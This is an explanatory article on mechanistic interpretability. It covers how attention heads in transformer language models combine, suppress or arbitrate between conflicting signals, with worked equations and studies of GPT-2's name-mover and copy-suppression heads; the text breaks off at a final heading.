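# Attention heads and conflicting signals in transformer language models

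## How attention heads work and what resolving a conflict could mean

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Most current chatbots use such a model. The model contains attention heads, small units that carry information from earlier words to later ones. The smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, has 144 of them, and large models have thousands.

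A prompt can contradict what a model learned from its training text. Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "Lionel Messi plays basketball" and then asks which sport Messi plays. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, raise the probability of "football", while the prompt raises the probability of "basketball". People tend to say that the model has resolved the conflict whichever word it outputs, but that phrase covers several quite different processes. Whether attention heads resolve anything depends on which process is meant.

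### From a prompt to the next token

Before a language model processes the prompt "Lionel Messi plays basketball. Q: What sport does Lionel Messi play? A:", a program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then looks up a vector for each token, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a vector to which every later component adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and through which all layers communicate.

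Each layer makes two additions. With $x$ for the residual stream, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a standard layer as

$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attn}(x), \qquad x_{\text{new}} = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(x').$$

The attention part contains the heads, which run in parallel and bring in information from other positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. MLPs often transform the information that heads bring in, and they often retrieve facts. For example, MLPs may add something football-related at the position of "Messi", while heads carry "basketball" forward from the first sentence.

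Modern models also normalise the vector before each of these steps. The usual version, LayerNorm, subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and applies a learned scale and offset. The divisor depends on everything in the stream, so a very large contribution from one component shrinks the others in proportion. Researchers usually hold the divisor fixed for a given prompt, an approximation that lets them treat the stream as a plain sum.

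After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The model outputs a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

### Inside one head

A head has four learned matrices. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, with $x_i$ for the (normalised) vector at position $i$, the head first computes a query, a key and a value at each position:

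$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W_K, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V.$$

It then scores each position $j$ up to and including $i$ by how well the key there matches the query at $i$, and turns the scores into weights that sum to 1:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}.$$

Here $d_h$ is the width of the head, often 64 or 128. Finally the head averages the values with those weights and projects the result back to the size of the residual stream:

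$$o_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O.$$

The vector $o_i$ is what the head adds at position $i$.

The four matrices work in pairs. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ matter only through their product $W_Q W_K^{\top}$, the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. $W_V$ and $W_O$ matter only through $W_V W_O$, the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from there into its output. Elhage and colleagues found that this split causes errors in a model with a single attention layer. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because where it attends and what it writes are determined separately. The same limit applies when signals conflict. Once a head attends to a position, its OV circuit treats the vector there the same way, regardless of what made the head attend to it.

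If a head's score is 2 for the token "basketball" and 1 for the token "Messi", and we ignore all other tokens, their weights are about 0.73 and 0.27, since $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$. If the score for "basketball" rises to 3, its weight rises to 0.88 and the weight of "Messi" falls to 0.12, even though the score for "Messi" hasn't changed. Within a head, one token can therefore gain weight only if others lose it. This trade-off doesn't exist between heads, because each head has its own softmax, with weights that sum to 1.

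Newer models vary the design. Llama 3, for example, uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. The same formulas still apply, but the heads are slightly less separate than in GPT-2.

### Kinds of conflict

The Messi prompt sets context against memory. The standard test of this conflict comes from *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023), which also separated "memory heads" from "in-context heads" by which answer they promote. In each prompt, the model is given a false capital for a country, such as London for Poland, and then asked for that country's capital. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the test on 31 models and added five other topics, including athletes and their sports. Averaged over the models, the memorised answer won in 22 percent of the prompts about athletes and 58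 percent of those about official languages.

Such a test needs a fact that the model has learned. Fouilhé and colleagues tested models without a contradiction in the prompt and found that GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models (up to 2.8 billion parameters) could not recall any of the book authors. When those models repeat a false author from the prompt, they are not overriding a learned fact.

Two parts of the context can also contradict each other. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave models a question and two documents with incompatible answers, one dating the first Pokémon game to 1996 and the other to 1989. Instructions can conflict too. In the benchmark from *How Language Models Choose Sides*, by Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), the system prompt, where a developer puts standing instructions, may require an answer in JSON (a data format) while the user asks for plain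 prose. Developers usually intend the system prompt to take precedence. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) uses pairs of opposed personas with equal authority, so neither takes precedence.

These cases differ in what a head can attend to. Two conflicting documents or instructions are both in the prompt as tokens, so a head can attend to one and not the other. The Messi prompt doesn't contain the word "football", so the learned fact can come only from the weights, perhaps through what earlier layers have added at the position of "Messi". A finding about one kind of conflict may therefore not apply to another.

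### Research methods

Direct logit attribution measures a component's direct contribution to a token's logit by multiplying the component's output by the token's unembedding vector. Subtracting the contribution for "football" from the contribution for "basketball" shows which logit the component directly raises more, but leaves out its effects through later components.

Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, an average, or a value from an unrelated prompt to see what changes. Using zero can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Later components sometimes offset part of the damage, an effect researchers call self-repair.

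*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines activation patching as overwriting activations during one run with activations saved from a run on another input. In a simple example from *PatchLens* (2026), the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A third run processes the Colosseum prompt with one activation taken from the Eiffel run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the change in that context.

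Path patching measures how changing one head affects a chosen receiver along one route. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) freezes the other heads at their original values so that the change cannot reach the receiver through them.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as which answer the model will give, from a model's activations. *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses that a probe measures whether information is available, not whether the model uses it. Researchers therefore often follow a probe with steering, in which they add a chosen vector to the residual stream during a run and check whether the output changes.

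### What would count as resolving

The weakest candidate meaning is *selection*, in which a head gives more weight to one token position than to another, as in the softmax example. To show it, researchers can read the weights, then change them while keeping the values fixed and check whether the answer changes accordingly. The weights alone are poor evidence. Ferrando and colleagues point out that they don't reflect the size of the vectors being averaged, and Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that attention patterns can often mislead. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) reports two heads, L10H7 and L11H10 (layer and head number), that strongly favoured the true answer over the false one given in the prompt, yet attended mainly to the false one. For the Messi prompt, this would mean attending to "basketball" while favouring "football".

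In *summation*, no component needs to detect the disagreement. Suppose some heads add 3.0 to the logit of "basketball", other heads and MLPs add 2.5 to "football", and nothing else distinguishes the two words. "Basketball" then leads by 0.5, which makes it about 1.6 times as probable. Direct logit attribution would show the opposing contributions, but stronger evidence of summation is that each contribution stays the same size when an experimenter removes the other. If the football components still contribute 2.5 after the basketball heads are ablated, the two contributions were combined only when the logits were added up.

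If the football side shrinks instead, some component was reading the basketball signal. In *conditional suppression*, a later component reads an earlier signal and writes against it. Path patching can test for this, since blocking the route from the earlier component to the later one should weaken the suppression. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) examines what the suppression is conditional on, and whether these heads target the false answer in particular or suppress copied tokens in general. One control is a prompt that says Messi plays football. A head that also suppresses "football" there is responding to repetition rather than disagreement.

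*Arbitration* is considerably more demanding, because some component or circuit must represent the fact that the sources disagree and choose between them by a rule that holds across cases. *Silent Arbitration* and Fouilhé and colleagues use the word more loosely, to describe which source a model ends up following. Claims of arbitration in the strict sense need stronger evidence. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, set out suitable tests for whether a model represents something. The internal signal should respond to the thing (sensitivity), respond most strongly only to that thing (specificity) and play a causal role in the behaviour. A signal for "these sources disagree" should therefore rise when the prompt has Messi playing basketball and stay low when it has him playing football, and changing the signal should change how the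 model picks its answer.

Several existing experiments contain pieces of such a test. Assefa and Cho compared contradictory documents with agreeing documents and with single ones, and found that the signal they had located in MLPs was stronger under contradiction. This is the right sort of control, but the sign of their signal tracks which document wins, and plain summation would also leave a trace of the winner. Balp-Straffon and colleagues concede more generally that a model that sometimes follows the system and sometimes the user must encode the difference somewhere. They also show that a good probe score can mean little. A classifier that saw only labels for the type of conflict, its direction and the style of the wording, and nothing from inside the model, predicted the winner with 80 percent balanced accuracy, so a probe has to beat that figure rather than chance.

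One way to check whether a model follows a rule about whom to trust is to put both instructions in the user's message, as Balp-Straffon and colleagues did with the same pairs of instructions. If an instruction wins as often there as it does from the system prompt, the model is not going by who gave it. Another check is to reword the question, and models do badly on it. Fouilhé and colleagues report that phrasing alone changed the rate of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points, with Qwen3-14B as their example (their abstract gives 80). A rule like "trust the prompt" seems unlikely to produce a change that large, though a model could still follow some narrower rule for certain wordings.

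In *deliberation*, the model writes out the competing considerations and reads them back before it answers. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) used prompts that ask for this by telling the model to identify the entity, reason about how the context relates to what it has learned, and only then answer. Attention heads still do the reading, but they can now attend to the considerations as written tokens. Because the written reasoning may not affect the answer, one would test it by editing or deleting it and seeing whether the answer changes.

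None of the five implies that the model tells the user about the conflict. Even when prompted to disclose the disagreement, the small Qwen model that Assefa and Cho studied mentioned it in only 35.3 percent of its answers. The models in *Silent Arbitration* often recognised an incompatibility when asked directly but rarely mentioned it while doing the task. A model's failure to mention a conflict is therefore weak evidence that it did not detect the conflict internally.

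### What it means for heads to be independent

Whether heads settle a conflict jointly depends on whether they affect one another, and "independent" has at least three meanings in this literature.

Calling attention heads independent can mean that they exchange nothing while they compute. Elhage and colleagues use "independent and additive" to describe heads in the same layer, which all read the same vectors and whose outputs are added together. Heads in different layers are not independent in this sense, since a later head can use what an earlier one wrote. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tested 28,512 possible links between GPT-2's heads and found that 1,051 of them, under 4 percent, passed its statistical threshold. These links typically spanned five layers.

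It can also mean a lack of statistical overlap. *HydraHead* (2026) compared the outputs of heads within each layer of Qwen3-1.7B and found that most layers contain at least one pair whose outputs point in nearly unrelated directions. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compared attention scores instead and found that heads differ more from one another in the middle layers than in early or late ones. Neither result shows whether heads exchange information, because two heads in one layer could produce almost identical outputs without any contact if they read the same input with similar matrices.

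Finally, it can mean that removing one head doesn't change the effect of another. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found clear cases where this fails. They chose heads that each made the Gemma-2b model more likely to give the memorised answer when removed alone, then intervened on several at once. With a long, persuasive passage arguing for the false answer, the probability of the intended answer rose from 0.03 to 0.24 with three heads, but only to 0.14 with ten.

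Such an interaction does not prove that the heads communicate, because a later component may read both heads' outputs, or the choice of metric may produce the interaction by itself. Suppose that two heads each add 1 to the logit of "basketball" relative to that of "football", starting from a tie, and that neither head affects the other. The first raises the probability of "basketball" from 0.50 to 0.73, but the second raises it only from 0.73 to 0.88. The heads therefore seem to weaken each other when their effects are measured in probabilities, even though their effects on the logits are independent.

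## What the equations allow heads to exchange

Heads in the same layer exchange no information while they run. A head can pass information only to heads in later layers. Both points follow from the formulas for a single head, and they limit what it could mean for heads to resolve a conflict together.

### Heads in the same layer

The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer describes an attention layer in a way that seems to mix the heads. At a given position, each head $h$ computes a weighted average of its values, $r^h$. The layer joins these averages end to end into one long vector and multiplies that vector by a single output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this gives the same result as adding up separate outputs. In the smallest GPT-2, each of a layer's 12 heads produces 64 numbers, so the long vector has 768 entries and the output matrix has 768 rows. The first 64 rows only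 ever multiply the first head's numbers, the next 64 rows only the second head's, and so on. We can therefore cut the matrix into one block per head:

$$\big[\,r^1 \;\; r^2 \;\cdots\; r^H\,\big]\begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 \\ W_O^2 \\ \vdots \\ W_O^H \end{bmatrix} = r^1 W_O^1 + r^2 W_O^2 + \cdots + r^H W_O^H .$$

Suppose one head produces the number 2, another produces 3, and the output matrix has the rows $(1, 0)$ and $(1, -1)$. Multiplying the joined vector $(2, 3)$ by the matrix gives $(5, -3)$. The heads' separate contributions, $(2, 0)$ and $(3, -3)$, add up to the same vector. Programmers prefer the joined version because one large multiplication runs faster than many small ones. Researchers who study heads often write the sum directly, as *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) does.

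Heads in the same layer can't read one another's outputs because they all take the same input, the residual stream as it stood before the layer began. Each head applies its own parameters to that input, and the layer adds the heads' outputs to the stream only afterwards (Boué, 2025, *Deep learning for pedestrians*). If an experimenter replaces one head's output with zeros, the other heads in that layer still produce the same outputs at every position.

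Such heads can still look coordinated because training adjusted them together. Elhage and colleagues mention that a head may give no weight to a pattern because another head already handles it. This division of labour is fixed during training, so the heads don't need to exchange information when the model processes a prompt.

Heads in the same layer still can't exchange results under grouped-query attention. Each head has its own queries, attention weights and block of the output matrix, and the model computes a group's shared keys and values before any head in the group has produced a result. Because the values are shared, editing one value vector changes the output of every head in the group, which an experimenter could mistake for communication. Standard models don't connect heads within a layer, though some experimental architectures do.

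### Three kinds of composition

Suppose that head A, in an early layer, adds $o_i$ to the stream at position $i$ and $o_j$ at position $j$. Head C, in a later layer, then reads $x_i + o_i$ and $x_j + o_j$. If we ignore normalisation, other components and the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, and write $W_{QK}$ for C's QK circuit, C's score for attending from $i$ to $j$ is

$$(x_i + o_i)\,W_{QK}\,(x_j + o_j)^{\top} = x_i W_{QK} x_j^{\top} + o_i W_{QK} x_j^{\top} + x_i W_{QK} o_j^{\top} + o_i W_{QK} o_j^{\top}.$$

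The term $o_i W_{QK} x_j^{\top}$ is *query composition*, in which A changes C's query. The term $x_i W_{QK} o_j^{\top}$ is *key composition*, in which A changes how well position $j$ matches C's query. In *value composition*, A changes what C copies when it attends to $j$, because C's value there is $(x_j + o_j) W_V$.

Key composition can produce one side of a conflict by itself. In the prompt "Lionel Messi plays basketball. Everyone knows that Lionel Messi plays", an early head that always attends to the previous token adds, at "basketball", the information that "plays" came just before. At the final "plays", a later head's query matches this information, so the head attends to "basketball" and copies it. Elhage and colleagues call the later head an induction head, and found that such heads also continue repeated sequences of random tokens. The signal for "basketball" therefore needs two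 heads, but neither has to process anything about sport or whether the sentence is true.

Query and value composition both occur in a circuit that completes "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". At the second "John", a duplicate-token head adds the information that the name has already appeared. Inhibition heads carry this information to the final position (value composition). Their output there changes the query of a mover head, which copies names, so that it attends less to "John" (query composition).

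Value composition only relays information. If C attends from $i$ to $j$ and A attended from $j$ to $k$, the relayed part of C's output is

$$\sum_{j}\sum_{k} a^{C}_{ij}\,a^{A}_{jk}\; x_k\, W_V^A W_O^A\, W_V^C W_O^C .$$

The two heads act like a single head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head, with its own attention pattern and OV circuit. It can do things that an ordinary head can't easily do, such as attend to the subject of the previous clause. To measure how much virtual heads matter, Elhage and colleagues fixed all the attention patterns in a two-layer model without MLPs and limited how many heads in a row a signal could pass through. Virtual heads made little difference to the model's predictions, though the researchers suspect that larger models rely on them more.

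The term with both $o_i$ and $o_j$ matters most for arbitration because it multiplies two earlier outputs. Suppose earlier components have written the remembered sport at the final position and the prompt's sport at the position of "basketball", with each sport represented by a direction at right angles to the others. A later head's QK circuit could give a score of −1 when the two sports match and 0 when they differ. If the head can attend to only one other position, which scores 0, it gives the "basketball" position a weight of 0.27 when prompt and memory agree and 0.50 when they disagree. The equations therefore allow a single head to detect a disagreement, but they don't establish whether any trained model contains such a head.

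### Which heads can read which

Since the residual stream is a sum, multiplying A's output matrix by C's query matrix, $W_O^A W_Q^C$, shows how strongly C's query depends on A's output. This product acts like a direct connection between the two heads, even when many layers lie between them, though the model never stores it. Elhage and colleagues call such products *virtual weights*. If the product is zero, the two heads use disjoint subspaces, so A writes only along directions that C's query ignores and has no direct effect on it.

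The residual stream is too small for every head to have its own subspace. In the smallest GPT-2, the stream has 768 dimensions, enough for 12 separate 64-dimensional subspaces, but the model has 144 heads. MLPs add to the shortage. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain 100 times as many MLP neurons as the stream has dimensions.

Once a component has written a signal to the residual stream, it stays there unless a later component cancels it. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports hints that some heads and neurons do this by reading a signal and writing its negative, and suggests that they free up space in the stream. This makes conflict resolution harder to identify, because a head that cancels the signal for "basketball" may be clearing away information the model no longer needs rather than resolving a conflict.

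The actual overlap between heads' subspaces is hard to summarise. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compared the subspaces that heads' OV circuits read from and write to, and found a very weak tendency for heads to read from distinct subspaces and write to slightly less distinct ones. Heads that attend to the previous token mostly wrote to different subspaces.

The number of possible exchanges grows quickly with depth. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) writes out the stream after two heads have acted in sequence and finds eight terms at one position, four of them token embeddings and four position embeddings. A third head could use any of these terms in its queries or keys. The smallest GPT-2 has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and any of the three kinds of composition could link each pair.

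### From possible links to used ones

These equations show which exchanges a transformer could make, and they are the same for a trained model and for one with random weights. To find out which exchanges a trained model makes, researchers have to examine its weights and then intervene while it runs.

The simplest measure of the weights is the composition score that Elhage and colleagues introduced:

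$$\frac{\lVert W_1 W_2 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_1 \rVert_F\,\lVert W_2 \rVert_F}.$$

Here $W_1$ is the earlier head's OV circuit and $W_2$ is the later head's QK or OV circuit. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In their two-layer model, the score first seemed to show key composition with a single first-layer head and almost nothing else. They later found a bug in their code, and the corrected scores showed that two of the induction heads also rely on another head, which attends to the last several tokens.

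Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found in *Talking Heads* that, in GPT-2, the plain score wasn't reliably higher for heads already shown to interact than for random pairs. They therefore split each head's matrices into 64 components, each of which reads along one direction and writes along one direction. Scoring the components separately made the links stand out. One component of the inhibition head L8H6 had a score with the mover head L9H9 that was five standard deviations above the average for that head's components.

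They checked these links by editing the model. On prompts like the one about John and Mary, they measured how much more attention L9H9 gives to "Mary" than to the first "John". Deleting the best-scoring component from one inhibition head generally cut this difference by 7 to 14 percent, although L7H3 had little effect. Keeping only the best-scoring component in each inhibition head reduced the difference from about 0.7 to 0.3. Keeping only the component with the largest singular value, along which each head writes most strongly, reduced it to 0.04, so a head's largest output is a poor guide to what another head uses.

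Merullo and colleagues found that a single direction can carry the signal from L8H10 to L9H9. When they replaced L8H10's whole output with a vector along that direction, they could make L9H9 avoid either the first name or the second by changing the vector's sign and length. The signal encodes a position in the prompt, not the name or the reason for avoiding it. When they swapped the signals in these one-dimensional channels between similar prompts, the model's preference for the correct name fell by 97.5 percent on average, but the model switched to the other name in only 35 percent of cases.

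Such a channel also has limited capacity. In a second task, GPT-2 had to name the one item missing from a repeated shopping list. Merullo and colleagues set three inhibition components by hand and found that different regions of the three-dimensional space of values made L9H9 attend to different items. With around ten items, the regions became small and fragmented. Setting the components to values in the right region raised accuracy on three-item lists from 64 to 86 percent, so the unmodified model doesn't fully use the channel.

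Failing to find a channel in the weights is weak evidence that none exists. Merullo and colleagues found no clear component for key composition between a previous-token head and an induction head, although induction heads depend on this composition. Their query and key scores also don't carry over directly to most current open models, which use rotary position embeddings that rotate queries and keys according to their positions. The method did find a similar inhibition channel in Pythia-160m, but without further changes to the score, one can confirm such links there only through value composition and path patching.

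Even a strong link in the weights may go unused on a given prompt. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) therefore starts from one head attending from one token to another. Its method, ACC++, splits the residual stream into what each earlier component wrote and looks for a small set of contributions whose removal would stop the head from attending there. It then repeats this for each component it finds, which gives a circuit for that prompt.

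### One conflict, with and without an exchange

Suppose head A adds 3.0 to the logit of "basketball", head B adds 2.2 to the logit of "football", and nothing else distinguishes the two words. The logit of "basketball" is then 0.8 higher, so it gets $1/(1+e^{-0.8})$, or 69 percent, of the two words' combined probability. This is summation, since neither head's output depends on the other's.

If a later head C reads A's output and subtracts 1.5 from the logit for "basketball", that word's lead becomes −0.7 and its share falls to 33 percent. This suppression is conditional because C subtracts only when A has written its signal. Some heads in GPT-2 do something similar, which researchers call copy suppression.

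The output alone can't show that C depends on A, since a head that always subtracts 1.5 would give the same 33 percent. Removing A separates the cases:

| Later head | Share of "basketball", all heads intact | Share of "basketball", A removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 10% |
| C subtracts 1.5 only if A has written | 33% | 10% |
| C always subtracts 1.5 | 33% | 2% |

Removing A lowers the "basketball" logit by 3.0 if there is no later head or if C always subtracts. It lowers the logit by only 1.5 if C's subtraction depends on A, because removing A also removes the subtraction. Direct logit attribution would give A a value of 3.0 in all three cases.

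*Beyond Importance* (2026) separates direct and indirect effects of this kind in GPT-2. It inserts an early contribution from another prompt, then holds the later layers at the values they had on the original prompt. The inserted contribution can still reach the output directly through the residual stream, so any shift back towards the original answer must come from removing the later layers' response to it.

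C can suppress conditionally without detecting a conflict. If we remove B and keep A, C still subtracts 1.5, and "basketball" has a probability of 82 percent. C's behaviour could depend on the disagreement only if C also read B's output.

### Normalisation and MLPs

Normalisation means that real transformers aren't purely additive between layers. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, show why this connects signals that would otherwise be separate. Let the stream be the sum of a signal $x_A$ and a signal $x_B$ in different subspaces, and let $P_A$ be the operation that picks out $x_A$. After the simplest kind of normalisation, which divides by the vector's length, a later head reads

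$$P_A\,\frac{x_A + x_B}{\lvert x_A + x_B\rvert} = \frac{x_A}{\lvert x_A + x_B\rvert}.$$

So $x_B$ affects the result even though the head does not read from its subspace. If $x_A$ has length 3 and $x_B$ has length 4 at right angles to it, the total length is 5 and the head reads a signal of 0.6, compared with 1 without $x_B$. The interference disappears only if the total length never changes. For independent signals, this requires each signal to keep a constant length and to be at right angles to the others.

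Normalisation uses a separate divisor for each position, so it can change where a head attends. Suppose a head's score is 2.0 for "basketball" and 1.9 for "Messi". If some component lengthens the vector at "basketball" by 10 percent, along directions this head doesn't read, the score there falls to 1.82 and "Messi" gets more weight. Menary and colleagues call a complete switch of this kind circuit collapse. When they artificially changed vector lengths by up to 10 percent in models trained to do addition, it happened about 1 percent of the time.

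They expect trained models to handle this interference on familiar inputs, and think it more likely to matter for unusual combinations of information. A prompt that contradicts a well-known fact might be such a combination, but they didn't test that. The last normalisation, just before the logits, is less of a concern because it divides all contributions by the same number. Leaving aside the layer's fixed learned offset, it can change the size of a lead but can't reverse it. If the divisor grows by 10 percent, the lead of 0.8 shrinks to 0.73 and the share of "basketball" falls from 69 to 67 percent.

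MLPs allow much stronger interactions. For example, a neuron might output $\max(0,\, a + b - 1)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the amounts that heads A and B have added along the direction it reads. If each head adds 1, the neuron outputs 1, but if either head is missing, it outputs 0. It therefore responds only to the combination and can write the result back to the stream for later heads to use. GPT-2's neurons use a smoother function with a similar effect. In most models, an MLP can combine the outputs of its own layer's heads before the next layer's heads run.

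In the earlier equations, Elhage and colleagues expanded a model without MLPs into a sum of separate paths by holding the attention patterns fixed. The MLP's nonlinear function prevents that expansion, and MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Neurons could thus resolve a conflict between two heads' signals without involving any later head.

### From one token to the next

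Within one forward pass, a head can use the outputs of heads in earlier layers but can't influence them, so two heads can't exchange information back and forth. The longest possible chain of heads, each using the previous one's output, has one head per layer, or 12 heads in the smallest GPT-2.

This holds across positions too. What layer 9 writes at the position of "basketball" is available to layer 10 and above at every later position, including those of tokens the model generates afterwards. It is never available to layers 1 to 9, and can affect them only by influencing which token the model outputs, because that token becomes part of the input to the next run.

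A token carries very little information about the computation that produced it. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so one token conveys at most 16 bits, while the residual stream at each position contains 768 numbers. If the model outputs "basketball", the early layers receive the same input on the next run whether the word's probability was 69 or 99 percent. That input contains no information about the competing signal for "football", though later layers may still read traces of it at earlier positions. If the model instead writes "Messi is a footballer, but the text says basketball", heads in every layer can attend to either candidate.

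## Circuits in which one head suppresses another's prediction

The equations allow a later head to use what an earlier head wrote and write output that counteracts it. Researchers have found trained heads that do this in GPT-2 Small. They have also found heads that suppress a word less directly, by steering a later head's attention away from the word so that it doesn't get copied.

### How GPT-2 Small chooses between two names

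Given "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small usually outputs "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object, who receives the drink. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues tested 100,000 such sentences. The model gave the recipient's name a higher logit than the giver's in 99.3 percent of them, and the average difference was 3.56.

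To find the heads responsible, they worked backwards from the output with path patching. For each head, they inserted the output that the head produced on the same sentence with three unrelated names, which removes the information about who is repeated. They then measured how much the lead of "Mary" shrank. Having found the heads that act on the output, they searched for the heads that act on those, and so on back to the first layer. (In labels such as L3H0, layers and heads are counted from 0.)

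The circuit begins at the second "John", where the duplicate-token heads L0H1 and L3H0 attend to the first "John" and write information about its position. The induction heads L5H5 and L6H9 supply similar information indirectly. They attend from the second "John" to the word "and" because two previous-token heads, L2H2 and L4H11, have already recorded there that "John" came just before it. Later heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John", but Wang and colleagues didn't work out how.

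The remaining steps happen at the final word, "to". Four inhibition heads (L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10) give the second "John" about half their attention and copy the information from there. The name movers L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 use this information in their queries, so they attend mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59. A name mover copies whatever name it attends to. When Wang and colleagues calculated what these heads would write if they attended entirely to one name, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95 percent of cases, compared with under 20 percent for an average head.

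The inhibition heads therefore change where later heads attend. When Wang and colleagues patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Short accounts of the circuit often confuse this with suppressing an answer directly. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes these heads as suppressing the wrong answer, which they do only indirectly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes a GPT-5 answer that wrongly describes them as lowering the logit of the repeated name at the final position. The same answer lists L5H8 as a standard induction head, although the original paper lists L5H5 and L6H9 and classes L5H8 as a "fuzzy" one with weak attention. The difference matters for conflicts because the losing candidate never gets copied if a head redirects attention, whereas if a head lowers a logit, the copying still happens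 and the two contributions compete.

### A conflict between two signals in the circuit

The inhibition heads write two signals, one for the position of the first "John" and one for the name itself. Both normally steer the name movers away from "John". Wang and colleagues patched in the inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences so that one signal steered the name movers away from "John" and the other steered them away from "Mary". The table gives the resulting logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", so a negative number means "John" was ahead.

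| Name signal steers away from | Position signal steers away from "John" | Position signal steers away from "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| "John" | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| "Mary" | 1.77 | −3.16 |

These numbers are close to a simple sum. Let $p$ be 1 if the position signal steers away from "John" and −1 if it steers away from "Mary". Let $t$ be 1 or −1 in the same way for the name signal, and 0 if that signal concerns an unrelated name. The lead is then approximately

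$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,t,$$

with an average error of 7 percent of the original lead. When the signals disagree, the position signal wins because it has the larger coefficient. That fits Merullo and colleagues' finding that the channel between an inhibition head and a name mover encodes a position. It is also the clearest case of summation in the circuit, since the result requires no component to register that the signals disagree.

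Two more heads, L10H7 and L11H10, attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the logit of whatever name they attend to. These *negative name movers* attend mostly to "Mary", so they lower the logit of the correct answer. When Wang and colleagues removed both from the isolated circuit, the lead of "Mary" rose from about 3.1 to 4.07. They speculated that the two heads help the model to hedge.

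The full circuit has 26 heads and reproduces 87 percent of the model's lead when every other head is replaced by its average output. It is still incomplete, because an automated search found groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, by up to 3.09 logits. The heads also can't do the task without the MLPs. Removing all the MLPs except the first lowers the lead to −1.1.

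### Copy suppression in L10H7

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains why a head might regularly lower the probability of the correct answer without being defective. The explanation comes from studying L10H7 on ordinary web text similar to GPT-2's training data.

In the text "All's fair in love and", components in earlier layers raise the logit of "love", which has just appeared. At "and", L10H7's query contains this prediction and matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends there. Its OV circuit then lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war". In the John and Mary example, the name movers in layer 9 predict "Mary", so L10H7 also attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit, but not by enough to change the answer. The name mover L10H0 can't affect L10H7 because both are in layer 10, but L11H10 can use the output of all three name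 movers.

Two tests of the weights support this explanation. For the OV circuit, McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would write if it attended only to a given token, for each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7 percent of tokens, that token was among the ten whose logits fell most. For the QK circuit, they used a vector representing the prediction of a token as the query and compared it with the keys of all tokens. The predicted token's own key scored highest in 95.7 percent of cases.

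The second result might only show that the head matches identical words, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to look up input tokens and to score output tokens. The researchers therefore repeated the test with queries that represent the token as an input rather than as a prediction. The match was much weaker, so the head does respond to predictions. On real prompts, it also relies on other directions in the residual stream, which the researchers couldn't fully explain.

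L10H7's suppression of a word therefore depends on earlier components having predicted it, which is also why the head offsets part of the damage when an experimenter ablates the name movers. McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5 percent of completions on which the head mattered most, which account for half of its benefit to the model, and classed 80 percent of the sample as copy suppression. In GPT-2 Medium, the two heads that most clearly passed the QK test were also among the three that most strongly opposed the correct name. The researchers found weaker examples in Pythia models, which use separate input and output matrices, so copy suppression doesn't depend on GPT-2's shared matrix.

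### What the 76.9 percent measures

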